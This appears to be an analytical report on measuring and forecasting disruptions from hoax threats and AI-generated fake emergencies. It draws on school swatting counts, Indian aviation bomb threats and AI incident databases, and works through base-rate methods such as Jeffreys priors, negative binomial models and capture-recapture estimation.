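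The longest count of school swatting comes from the Educator's School Safety Network (2023), a non-profit that tracks violence in American schools. The network stopped collecting data during the pandemic, so the count has no figures between 2018–19 and 2022–23.

| School year | False reports | Share of all violent incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 69 | 18.4% |
| 2022–23 | 446 | 63.8% |
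| 2023–24 | 158 | 29.5% |
| 2024–25 | 124 | 25.3% |

*Violent Threats and Incidents in Schools* (Klinger, Klinger and Klinger, 2024) is based on media reports, which researchers read every day from August to June to log each incident. It therefore misses hoaxes that never reached the press. Journalists also tend to write one story about a wave of hoaxes across a region, and the researchers cannot always work out how many schools it affected. The count is probably too low as a result, especially in the worst weeks.

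Press coverage may have exaggerated the later fall as well. The Educator's School Safety Network believes that recorded threats against schools have declined mainly because threats have become too common to be news. It attributes the decline in swatting to prosecutions and stiffer penalties, but editors could also have lost interest in false reports. Even so, a fall of 72% in two years is too large for reduced coverage alone to explain.

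The K-12 School Shooting Database, a separate project, has a much higher figure of 723 for 2023. The exact period is uncertain because its chart is titled *Number of swatting hoaxes at schools from 2023-2024*, and Christian School Products, a trade publication, gives 724 for "the 2024 school year" without naming a source. If all 723 hoaxes happened in calendar 2023, the difference between calendar and school years cannot explain the gap. The Network's two school years that overlap with 2023 total only 604, even with the months outside that year included. In that case, the database must include hoaxes that the Network misses, or count every affected school where the Network counts one event.

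Sources also disagree about 2025. Security Sales & Integration's *School Shootings Down 30% Last Year* (2026) summarises a report by Omnilert that found swatting rose that year, whereas the Network's count fell in 2024–25. Both could be right, because the Network's year ended in June 2025 and it covers only schools, while the eight institutions Omnilert names are universities that went into lockdown that autumn. Omnilert also sells AI gun detection, so it has a commercial interest in a rising threat. Swatting was still a concern in September 2026, when Education Week's *School Safety* listed an article on new federal guidance for responding to these calls.

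### A few callers, many calls

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between about August 2022 and January 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. That is about five a week. He targeted high schools, universities, religious institutions, government officials and private individuals. Police Magazine (2025) reports that he was 16 when he made most of the calls and that he offered swatting for a fee.

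The Network logged 604 false reports at schools over the two school years in which the teenager was active. His share of them is unknown because many of his calls went to other kinds of target, but he alone made calls on the same scale as a national problem.

Other evidence from 2022 points to a small number of callers. Over about five weeks that autumn, hoaxers targeted 182 schools in 28 states, and most of the calls came from fewer than a dozen phone numbers, according to THE Journal's *Reports* (2022). Officials in Minnesota attributed false reports at 26 schools to the same person or group. Education Week (2023) reports that journalists at NPR and Wired separately traced dozens of calls to TextNow, an online service that let anyone in the world call from an American number after providing only an email address. In New York, callers targeted 36 schools in one week, and the governor said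 the calls were computer-generated and probably came from abroad, according to District Administration.

One caller can use several phone numbers, and a group can share one, so phone numbers don't show how many people made the calls. Prosecutions also give a skewed picture, because police will put far more effort into finding someone who has made 375 calls than someone who has made one. Indian police arrested only 13 people over hoax bomb threats in 2024, according to India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025). Rediff reports no arrests in the state of Karnataka, where airlines received 94 threats between 2021 and July 2025. The Indian wave may have come from a handful of people or from hundreds of copycats. The source of Europe's wave is just as uncertain. Matthew Borie, whose company advises airlines on threats to flights, told the Associated Press that it could be one sender, copycats following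 a first threat, or a state.

### Why last year's total is a poor forecast

Averaging the previous four years would have predicted about 23 threats to airlines in India in 2024, but there were 728. For 2025, assuming another tenfold rise would have predicted more than 7,000 threats, and assuming no change would have predicted 728. The actual pace was about 125 a year. The five-year average, 164, would have been the closest of these forecasts, but the same method had been too low by a factor of 32 the year before.

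The averages fail because waves dominate the totals. In 2024, an ordinary month in Indian aviation had about 30 threats, so October alone was worth nearly two years of ordinary months. A useful forecast has to estimate the ordinary rate and the chance of a wave separately, and a few years of data contain too few waves to pin down how often they come. (A standard measure of overdispersion, meaning counts that vary more than independent events would, puts a number on this.)

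A wave can also end quickly, since it may depend on very few people. The American count fell by 64% in one year, and India's fell from 687 threats in October 2024 to 51 in November. Indian officials changed how they assessed threats that October, but an action taken just before a fall may not be its main cause. For example, Filion's calls stopped in January 2024, halfway through a school year whose total was already heading far below the previous one, so removing him probably explains only part of the drop. The K-12 School Shooting Database attributes the waves to the response itself, because each hoax that brings out more than 100 officers perpetuates the cycle. If so, a wave might also fade once police and reporters stop rewarding the hoaxes, but nobody seems to have tested this.

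### Hoaxes that come with a picture

Hoaxers can divert an airliner with an anonymous email, and a phone call might have been enough to stop the trains at Lancaster. The older counts don't compare threats that included pictures with threats that didn't, so we can't tell from them how much a picture changes the decision to act. India's committee found 8% of threats specific enough to act on. If attaching a convincing photo of a device under a seat had raised that share to 16%, the number of serious disruptions would have doubled with no increase in threats. But a photo could also lower the share, because it gives the committee details to check, such as the seat fabric or the type of aircraft, and one wrong detail could expose a threat that would have been hard to dismiss as text.

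Bomb and gunman threats are also unusual because institutions have learned to act on them without evidence. A bomb is hidden, so a picture adds little to the claim that it exists, and the consequences of ignoring a real one are terrible. The AI cases in the table include leopards, monkeys, damaged bridges and strangers in living rooms, and an anonymous email about any of those would probably have caused much less disruption. The older counts are therefore a reasonable guide to fake threats against schools but a poor guide to other hoaxes.

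The lesson about a few prolific callers may not carry over either. The "homeless man" prank spread because many people each tried it once on a friend or relative, so arresting one prolific caller does little to stop pranks of that kind.

The AI and pre-AI counts for American schools can be roughly compared because both rely on press reports. The table lists seven AI cases in the eleven months or so from October 2025, and the Network logged 124 false reports in the eleven months of its 2024–25 year. That is roughly one disruption from synthetic media for every 18 of the older kind. The true ratio could be quite different, because the AI list is less complete and one of its rows covers at least 11 schools. AI use is also only suspected in five of the seven cases.

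## What do AI incident databases count, and what do they miss?

Two public databases gather AI incidents continuously, unlike the news searches behind the 24 documented cases. Neither has a category for operational disruptions. Their totals also don't reliably measure how often AI does harm, since a total can rise just because an editor searched a new region or software entered one event twice.

### How an event becomes an entry

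Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. In about May 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). A group of 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions, and most contributors had come across an article and passed it on.

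In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A fake picture qualifies only if someone used it in the real world and it caused harm or nearly did.

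That question differs from the causal test for a disruption. The Carlisle Bridge picture passes the causal test even if a phone call would also have stopped the trains, but an editor who applied the database's question literally could reject the case for that reason. In practice, the editors accept fake emergencies, including the picture of the Soweto school on fire.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles on the same occurrence into an "event". Language models then label each AI-related event an incident, a hazard or unrelated, first from a summary and then article by article. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the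 most common one. The process identifies around ten incidents or hazards among about 1,000 events each day, although the same page elsewhere gives an average of 30.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these. A halted railway is clearly a disruption of critical infrastructure. A police search for a nonexistent leopard can only qualify as harm to a community, a phrase loose enough to cover a frightened neighbourhood where no service was disrupted. Partly because of this loose wording, the OECD's Monitor listed about 16,133 incidents and hazards in late June 2026, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident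 Database.

### One event, several entries

The Monitor's software adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears. Articles published later are likely to become a separate entry. A false police report can make the news when officers respond, again when they charge someone, and months later when that person pleads guilty, so one event could produce three entries. The software also compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones, and a language model decides whether to merge them, which should catch some duplicates.

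The remaining duplicates can badly distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the Monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. Removing duplicates and articles about the general problem left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

A single entry can also cover several events. The OECD's entry for the "homeless man" prank in Ireland, for example, covers more than one false burglary report. Editors at the AI Incident Database avoid some double counting by attaching later lawsuits and investigations to the original incident. But Atherton and McGregor allow them to record both a campaign and one of the events within it, so the database has a general entry for the same prank and another for the false report in St Petersburg, Florida.

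Labels can vary even within one entry. The OECD software classified three articles about the AI picture of Bellaire High School on fire. It labelled the ABC News article "complementary information", on the grounds that nobody had suffered injury, damage or a breach of rights. It labelled Gizmodo's an incident because it counted panic as a harm to the community. The explanation for the third article first concludes that the hoax falls short of an incident, then calls it one. Without that reversal, only one of the three labels would have supported the entry's status as an incident. None of the explanations mentions the refrigerant leak that actually caused the evacuation.

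"Complementary information" is not among the three labels in the OECD's description of its method, so the rules have probably changed since that description was written. They certainly changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older software. The OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match, but until it finishes, a rise in the count across that date could come from the new method.

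### What the editors went looking for

The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, a rise of 36%. Much of the growth reflects the editor's own research. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes concentrated searches of Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents missed earlier. In the following quarter, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage in Kosovo and warned against treating the resulting cluster as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

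Incident counts also depend on press interest. TIME reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but attributes part of the rise to greater media coverage. On the Monitor, the number of incidents has grown while their share of all AI news has fallen, but that share also reflects press attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the Monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, which can grow because the press has stopped covering another theme.

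Fake emergencies are a small part of either total. In Atherton's grouping of the 148 new incidents, 27 concern scams and 25 concern political influence. Another group of 12 combines pictures of events that never happened with a four-year catfishing campaign and an advertisement that altered a spokeswoman's voice without her consent. At least two of the 12, the Soweto fire and the escaped wolf in Daejeon, are disruptions. A forecaster who used growth in the whole database to predict railway halts would mostly be extrapolating from unrelated incidents, such as scams and political influence.

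The AI Incident Database can also take a long time to add a case. The Soweto fire hoax happened on 5 January 2026 and a newspaper reported it the next day, but according to the database, an editor created the entry on 24 July, 200 days after the event. Anyone who counted January's cases in June would have missed it.

Many incidents never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass: someone detects the harm, recognises that AI was involved, makes a record, discloses it, the database picks it up, and it fits the database's definition. If each filter let through 70% of cases, to use an invented figure, the reporting rate (the share of real events that reach a database or the press) would be only 12%. For disruptions, the second filter, recognising that AI was involved, may exclude the most cases. A dispatcher who sends officers to a false shooting has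 little reason to ask whether the caller's voice was synthetic, and may log the event only as a "hoax call".

### Company lists and police announcements

Other lists can reveal cases that a database missed, though some only reuse the same cases. For example, a tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity, so it is not an independent count.

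Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and deepfake detection, keeps its own incident list and benefits if that list is long and alarming. Its entry *Reported AI Hoax* describes a 28-year-old man in Odisha, eastern India, who circulated an AI-generated video and images of a Bengal tiger near villages, along with fake paw prints. Forest officials and police conducted a joint search and found no tiger, and the man admitted making the material. The search appears to pass all three tests for a disruption, yet it is not among the 24 cases in the table. The entry gives no date, so the case cannot be included in a yearly count. The company also filed it under "Political Disinformation", where someone looking for disruptions would be unlikely to find it.

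Police announcements have a different bias, because forces tend to publicise cases in which they have found the culprit and want to deter others. The Chinese police ministry's list of "typical" AI rumours, for example, reflects what the ministry punishes, whether or not a service stopped. A list built from police cases would also omit the only railway halt in the table, because British Transport Police never opened an investigation into the Carlisle Bridge picture.

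### Self-driving cars as a test

Press-based counts of most AI harms can't be checked for accuracy, because there is no independent record to compare them with. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because companies testing them must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, as well as the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025.

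The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Delays in press coverage don't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

They then sorted each month of each series into one of six phases modelled on epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck. If one series were in rapid expansion in 20% of months and the other in 30%, they would coincide there in about 6% of months even if they were unrelated. Adding up such coincidences over all the phases gave a chance agreement of 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of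 agreement, removes this element of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The comparison makes the database look worse than it should. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, which put those months in a phase that the official series never entered, because it had at least one collision every month. Those months therefore could not match. (The paper reports 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.) In the other 39 months, the phases agreed 13 times. If the official phases had a similar mix in those months, chance agreement would be about 21% and kappa about 0.15, which is better but still poor. The two series also cover different events, as the database's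 75 incidents include crashes outside California, incidents involving Tesla cars with a human supervising, and a navigation app that directed drivers towards a wildfire.

The aftermath of an accident in October 2023 is stronger evidence against relying on the counts. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents in the database rose because of the press coverage. The text of the entries was more useful, since Abraham and colleagues could identify from the reports alone when Cruise expanded in California and when it left.

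The same problem could affect disruptions caused by synthetic media if they become too common to be news, as may already have happened with threats against American schools.

### Did deepfake incidents change in March 2022?

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no official record to check against. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025, and asked whether the number had risen by more than the spread of the tools and public interest would predict. Their model has this form:

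log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × search interest + log(exposure)

Search interest is the popularity of "deepfake" on Google Trends. Exposure is based on stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star a project to bookmark it. The researchers added up the stars of eight leading deepfake projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. Since exposure has no coefficient, the model assumes that doubling the stars doubles the expected incidents. They fitted the model with a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that come in bursts.

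For each month, they then subtracted the log of the expected count from the log of the actual count and looked for dates when the average difference shifted. In the main analysis, they found a lasting rise from March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the difference averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the whole study period. Abraham and colleagues call the change irreversible and link it to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs.

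Roop first appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion that August, so neither can explain a break in March 2022. Stable Diffusion, an early free program that could generate an image of a burning school from a sentence, came out in August 2022, also too late. The raw count of incidents surged in 2023, which fits the tools' release dates much better. The star index may have moved the break earlier, because stars for tools that appeared in 2023 raise the expected count from then on, which cancels part of that year's surge.

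The date of the main break is also unstable. It moved to February 2022 when the researchers halved the weight of stars every six or 12 months. A run with the original 24-month half-life and apparently the same settings as the main analysis put it in September 2021. Allowing more breaks moved the start of the high period to January 2023. From February 2025, the difference in that version was back to about its long-run average, even though the database was recording 13.2 incidents a month, its highest rate.

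Before 2022, the database averaged 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so most months had none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the size of the step depends partly on the small number used in place of zero. The low counts also undermine the paper's finding that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced the risk. The researchers compared the three months before the policy with the three months after, and at those rates each period would contain about one incident or none.

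Despite these problems, the finding that deepfake incidents became much more common between 2021 and 2023 still holds, but it is weak evidence about fake emergencies. Someone who stars a face-swapping project may never run it, and faking a broken bridge, a bear or a stranger in a living room doesn't require swapping a face. ChatGPT generated the picture in the St Petersburg case. A better analysis would include general image generators and voice tools in its exposure measure, and would count only false emergencies rather than mixing them with scams, pornography and election videos.

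### Specifying what to count

Many of these problems begin when a forecaster uses a database's total without first deciding what to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, which stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them), risk event (the harm to count) and timeframe. The table below applies it to three kinds of disruption.

| Part of the question | Railways | Schools | Police |
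|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trains in Britain | Schools in the United States | Emergency calls in the United States |
| Opportunity | Due to run | Open for teaching | Caller relies on a picture, video or voice |
| Risk event | Held because of synthetic media showing danger | Closed, locked down, searched or late to open because of synthetic media | Officers sent to an emergency that synthetic media had faked |
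| Timeframe | Calendar year 2025 | School year 2025–26 | Calendar year 2025 |
| Known count | 32 trains, in one halt | One in Louisiana and some of at least 11 in Colorado | Several reported cases, no total |

The count depends heavily on how the risk event is worded. Lancaster counts as 32 if the event is a delayed train and as one if it is a halt. The Colorado threats could count as one case or as several schools. Five of the eight school cases in the earlier table are not counted in the schools column, because police or emergency services changed what they were doing while the school apparently carried on as usual.

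A search using these questions will also return partial matches, which meet only some parts of a question. Bellaire is one, because the picture did not cause the evacuation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question may be too narrow and needs rewriting.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure in two periods. In their example, Americans seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per exposure is not. A pattern is "escalating" when harm per exposure grows and exposure does not shrink, "concentrating"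 when fewer people are exposed but each faces as much harm or more, and "receding" when harm per exposure falls and exposure does not grow.

They also rank direct measurement as the best evidence, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgement. If experts cannot agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate.

The number of trains on a railway is easy to count, but it barely affects how many fake pictures reach a control room, so it is a weak measure of the opportunity for harm. The useful denominator is the number of fakes that reach railway staff, which nobody publishes. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem with deepfake scams, which they could not classify because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones go unreported.

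The numerator is also a problem. Mengesha and colleagues' method compares two positive estimates, but the table has no railway halts in 2024 and one in 2025, so there is no ratio to calculate. Estimating how many halts went unreported each year could supply the missing figure. Until someone does so, the trend in railway halts is "unclassifiable", which Mengesha and colleagues treat as a valid finding.

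## How can a base rate be estimated from so few cases?

One halted railway in four years cannot show a trend, but it can support a forecast with a wide range. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which assumes that one halt does not change the chance of another and that the rate of halts stayed constant from 2023 to 2026. Neither assumption quite fits hoaxes, but the model requires only a count of events and the length of time they cover.

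### From a count to a probability

If events occur at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, the chance of exactly k events in T years is

(λT)^k × e^(−λT) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of a year with no events is e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). A rate of 0.25 a year gives 22%.

However, λ is unknown. Dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a poor estimate when there are few events, and if there are none, it implies that a fake could never stop a train. A Bayesian forecaster instead starts with a probability distribution over all possible rates, called the prior, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(−½), and it leads to the same answer whether the forecaster works in events per year or years between events.

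The forecaster multiplies that weight by the chance of the data at each rate, which is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). The product is the new weight on each rate. Averaging e^(−λ) over the new weights gives (T ÷ (T + 1))^(k+½), and therefore

chance of at least one event next year = 1 − (T ÷ (T + 1))^(k+½)

In effect, the prior adds half an event to the count. Engineers do the same for equipment that seldom breaks. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA reference sheet by Adams, gives the failure rate as the number of failures plus 0.5, divided by total running time.

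For "a railway line stopped because of a fake image", the record covers the four years from January 2023, so T is 4 and T ÷ (T + 1) is 0.8. The chance of at least one halt in 2027 is then 1 − 0.8^(n + 0.5), where n is the number of halts on record. The one known halt, at Carlisle Bridge, puts the chance at about 28%. It would be about 11% with no halts and 43% with two.

The 28% averages over a wide range of possible rates. After one event in four years, the central 95% of the probability runs from 0.027 halts a year (one every 37 years) to 1.17 a year.

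Forecasters often use an older method, Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2). One halt in four yearly trials gives 33%. If each month is a trial instead, the chance of at least one halt in the next 12 months is 36%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the answer should not depend on how long each trial is. Their replacement also uses the Poisson model, but adds a whole event to the count instead of half an event.

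| Halts in four years | Jeffreys prior (adds ½) | Sevilla and Erdil (adds 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 2 | 43% | 49% |

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their added event makes the rule too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait. The Jeffreys prior has the same weakness in a milder form. For example, adding half an event separately for each of 50 national railways would predict about six halts a year even if none had ever happened. The half event should be added only once for the whole class.

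### What goes into k and T

AI is only suspected of having made the Lancaster picture, although OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) states it as fact. Assuming, for illustration, a 60% chance that AI made the picture, the forecast is 60% of the estimate from counting one halt plus 40% of the estimate from counting none, which comes to 21%.

A looser rule for inclusion would raise the estimate. In June 2026, a 50-year-old woman used AI to make a video of a ceiling collapsing on passengers in a Shanghai metro station. A real patch of coating, 15 centimetres square, had fallen from the ceiling at Jiangpu Road station the day before. 海口网's *上海地铁站内顶部大面积坠落？* (2026) reports the operator's statement that staff swept it up, put out a warning sign and ran trains as normal. Police detained the woman, but the metro did not stop, so the case does not count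 toward k. A forecaster who counted it would have two events and a forecast of 43%.

The length of the record affects the forecast even more. Four years is the right figure only if the searches would have found a halt in 2023 or 2024, and they covered those years much less thoroughly. Counting only 2025 and 2026, with the same single halt, raises the forecast from 28% to 46%.

### A class drawn around its first event

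Before December 2025, hardly anyone had reason to ask how often fake images stop trains. People became interested in the question because a fake image had just stopped trains, so the reference class was certain to contain at least one event.

To see how much this can distort a forecast, suppose that 20 kinds of service each suffer a halt of this sort once every 20 years on average. Over four years, about four halts will occur, probably in four different kinds of service. A forecaster then defines a reference class for each affected service and calculates a 28% chance of another halt in the next year, when the true chance is 5%. The estimates for the unaffected services would have been closer, at 11% each, but people rarely write forecast questions about events that have never happened.

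Sevilla and Erdil address a related problem, where the record begins with the first known event. Their example is pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population. Wikipedia lists three, the earliest in the second century, and nobody knows how early one could have occurred and still been listed. They don't count the first event, because a record that starts with an event necessarily includes it.

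The Carlisle Bridge record starts in January 2023, so the correction does not strictly apply, but the same reasoning does. Leaving the halt out gives 11%, which is probably too low, since the halt showed that a railway will stop trains because of a picture. Another approach is to count only the time since this class of event first existed. There was no second halt in the year from 4 December 2025, which gives 29%. The closeness to the original 28% is a coincidence. With so short a record, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

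Uncertainty about AI's role and the fact that the class was defined after the cases were known both lower the forecast, while the limited search for cases raises it. About one in five is a reasonable working figure for 2027, though a true chance of 5% or 50% would not be surprising.

### Wider classes

Widening the reference class makes it less likely that a single event determined its boundaries. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, shows how much the choice of class can matter even when the data are good. Its example is a forecast, made 288 days into Joe Biden's presidential term, of whether he would complete it. Of the 53 earlier terms that had lasted that long, 49 were completed, which suggests a 92% chance. Actuarial tables for a 78-year-old suggest 85%. Both are legitimate base rates, but the second implies nearly twice the risk.

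For fake images, the next broader class is all transport operators, including airports, ports, metros and road authorities. The count is still one, so the chance of at least one halt is still 28%, but that now covers every kind of transport. If a forecaster would have guessed, before hearing of any case, that half of such halts would fall on railways, the chance of at least one railway halt is about 16%. This result depends on that guess, because taking the railways' share from the record, where it is one out of one, would return the original 28%.

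The widest useful class is any public agency, including schools. It has 24 documented cases, or 16 if each wave of copying counts once. The chance of at least one case next year is 97% with 16 cases and above 99% with 24. The class is too wide for either figure to help a railway operator, so it is more useful to estimate how many disruptions to expect. The average is 16.5 ÷ 4, or about four a year, and the Poisson model's 90% forecast range is one to eight.

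### When events come in waves

That range assumes independent events, but hoaxers copy each other. In a Poisson process, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Indian airlines received 4, 2, 13, 71 and 728 hoax bomb threats in the years 2020 to 2024. The mean is 164 and the variance is about 100,000, roughly 600 times the mean. A Poisson forecast for 2025 based on those five years has a 95% interval of 136 to 191. None of the five years falls within that interval, and neither does the 2025 pace of about 125 a year.

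Deepfakes and self-driving cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. Abraham and colleagues rejected the Poisson model because the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in both of their sets of incidents.

The negative binomial model, which they used instead, lets the rate itself vary from one period to the next. It needs a second number, r, that sets how much:

variance = mean + mean² ÷ r

When r is very large, the second term vanishes and the model becomes Poisson. A small r allows long quiet stretches and occasional years with very high counts. For the Indian airlines, r = 164² ÷ (100,347 − 164), or about 0.27, which gives a 95% forecast range of zero to about 1,090.

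A simple mixture model is easier to explain to people who have to act on a forecast. It sorts years into quiet years and wave years and assigns each kind a probability. One of the five Indian years was a wave year. To estimate a probability rather than a rate, Adams adds 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of attempts, so the chance of a wave year is 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25%. Quiet years averaged 22.5 threats, and the wave year had 728. If counts within each kind of year are Poisson, the forecast runs from 14 to about 760.

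| Model fitted to 2020–2024 | 95% forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Poisson | 136 to 191 |
| Mixture of quiet and wave years | 14 to about 760 |
| Negative binomial | 0 to about 1,090 |

The mixture's average is 199, a total that is unlikely in either kind of year. Security planners should therefore staff for an ordinary year and keep a separate plan for a wave.

Both wider models have visible flaws. The negative binomial gives an 18% chance of a year with no threats, though airlines received two even in 2021, when few planes were flying. The mixture treats 2023, with 71 threats, as the same kind of year as 2021, and it can't account for a year like 2025, which had far too many threats for a quiet year and far too few for a wave. With five data points, r depends almost entirely on 2024. A Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, might describe copying better,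 but Abraham and colleagues had too little data to fit one reliably, and the record of disruptions is much smaller than theirs.

The number of AI cases also varies widely from year to year. With each wave counted once, the years from 2023 to 2026 have 1, 0, 8 and 7 cases, and the variance is about four times the mean. A negative binomial forecast for any public agency ranges from zero to 12 cases, compared with one to eight for the Poisson forecast. The chance of at least one case falls from 97% to about 84%, because the negative binomial has the same average but makes years with no cases more likely. Some of the variation must come from the limited searches for the first two years, so the true range is probably a little narrower.

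### Estimating what the lists missed

So far k has been the number of known events, which may leave out some that went unreported. Biologists with a similar problem estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* summarises a proposal by the political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to apply this method to under-reported events.

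Suppose one list has 20 disruptions, another has 30, and 10 appear on both. The second list caught half of the events on the first. If it caught half of everything, its 30 events imply a total of 60. This shortcut tends to err when lists are small, so analysts usually prefer Chapman's formula:

total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (shared events + 1) − 1

Here that is 21 × 31 ÷ 11 − 1, or about 58. The two lists contain 40 different events, so about 18 are on neither list. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which applied the formula to two sets of health records, also gives a way to calculate a 95% interval. For the invented lists, the interval runs from 40 to 77, and the lower end would mean that no events are missing.

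The reporting rate is 40 ÷ 58, or 69%, so four years of records contain as much information as 2.75 years of complete ones. Putting T = 2.75 into the Jeffreys formula with one known halt gives 37%, compared with 28% without the correction. The correction applies to forecasts of all halts, but not to forecasts that count only halts that reach the press.

Chapman's formula assumes that being on one list makes an event no more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents break this assumption because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the two main databases both collect news reports and favour dramatic events reported in English. Suppose that 200 disruptions occurred and only 60 reached the news. Two editors working separately from that news could easily produce the lists of 20 and 30 with 10 in common. The formula would again give 58, which is a good estimate of the 60 reported disruptions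 but leaves out the other 140.

Copying between lists makes the estimate worse. If the second editor adds cases from the first list, the overlap might rise from 10 to 18. The estimated total would then fall to 33, only one more than the 32 events already listed, and the record would look almost complete.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare disease registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the other registers, so cases tend to appear in both sources or in neither. It recommends adding a third source, because dependence between two lists cannot be detected from those lists alone. An analyst can then look only at events on the third list and check whether those also on the first are unusually likely to be on the second.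 Only one study in the review had used three sources.

The statistician Anne Chao devised an alternative estimator, which *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* used alongside Chapman's because dependence between sources distorts it less. It gives a lower bound on the total number of events. With several lists, a simple version estimates the number of missed events as the square of the number found on exactly one list, divided by twice the number found on exactly two. If 24 events appear on exactly one list and eight on exactly two, the estimate is 36 missed events.

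Missed events are probably also smaller than known ones, since a ten-hour closure attracts more reporters than a ten-minute one. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem with a regression that relates an incident's death toll to the lists that recorded it. The regression then predicts the toll for an incident on no list, instead of assuming it equals the average of the recorded tolls. The same method could be used to estimate the hours of service lost in unrecorded disruptions when calculating the total.

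For synthetic media, the most valuable second list would come from operational records, such as a railway's control-room log or a police force's dispatch records. These would include events that no journalist heard about, so their overlap with a press-based list could help estimate how many events both lists missed.

### Blending the hoax record with the AI record

The older record of hoaxes is long but only partly relevant, and the AI record is relevant but short. Pooling them outright would let the 797 false reports that the Educator's School Safety Network logged over four school years bury a handful of AI cases. Ignoring the older record would waste the best evidence on how hoaxes behave. A compromise is to decide how many years of AI record the older record is worth, and call that number w:

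blended rate = (k + ½ + w × older rate) ÷ (T + w)

As T grows, the AI record automatically comes to dominate the estimate. The value of w should depend on how similar AI hoaxes are to older ones. For threats against schools, where the older counts are a reasonable guide, a w of one year seems fair. For pictures of bears, it should be close to zero. For railways, the natural older record would be a count of trains stopped by false reports of damage.

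American schools have seven documented AI cases, the first in October 2025 and the other six in or after January 2026. The window is the whole of 2025 and 2026, because starting it at the first case would repeat the error described above. The AI record alone then gives a rate of 7.5 ÷ 2, or 3.75 cases a year.

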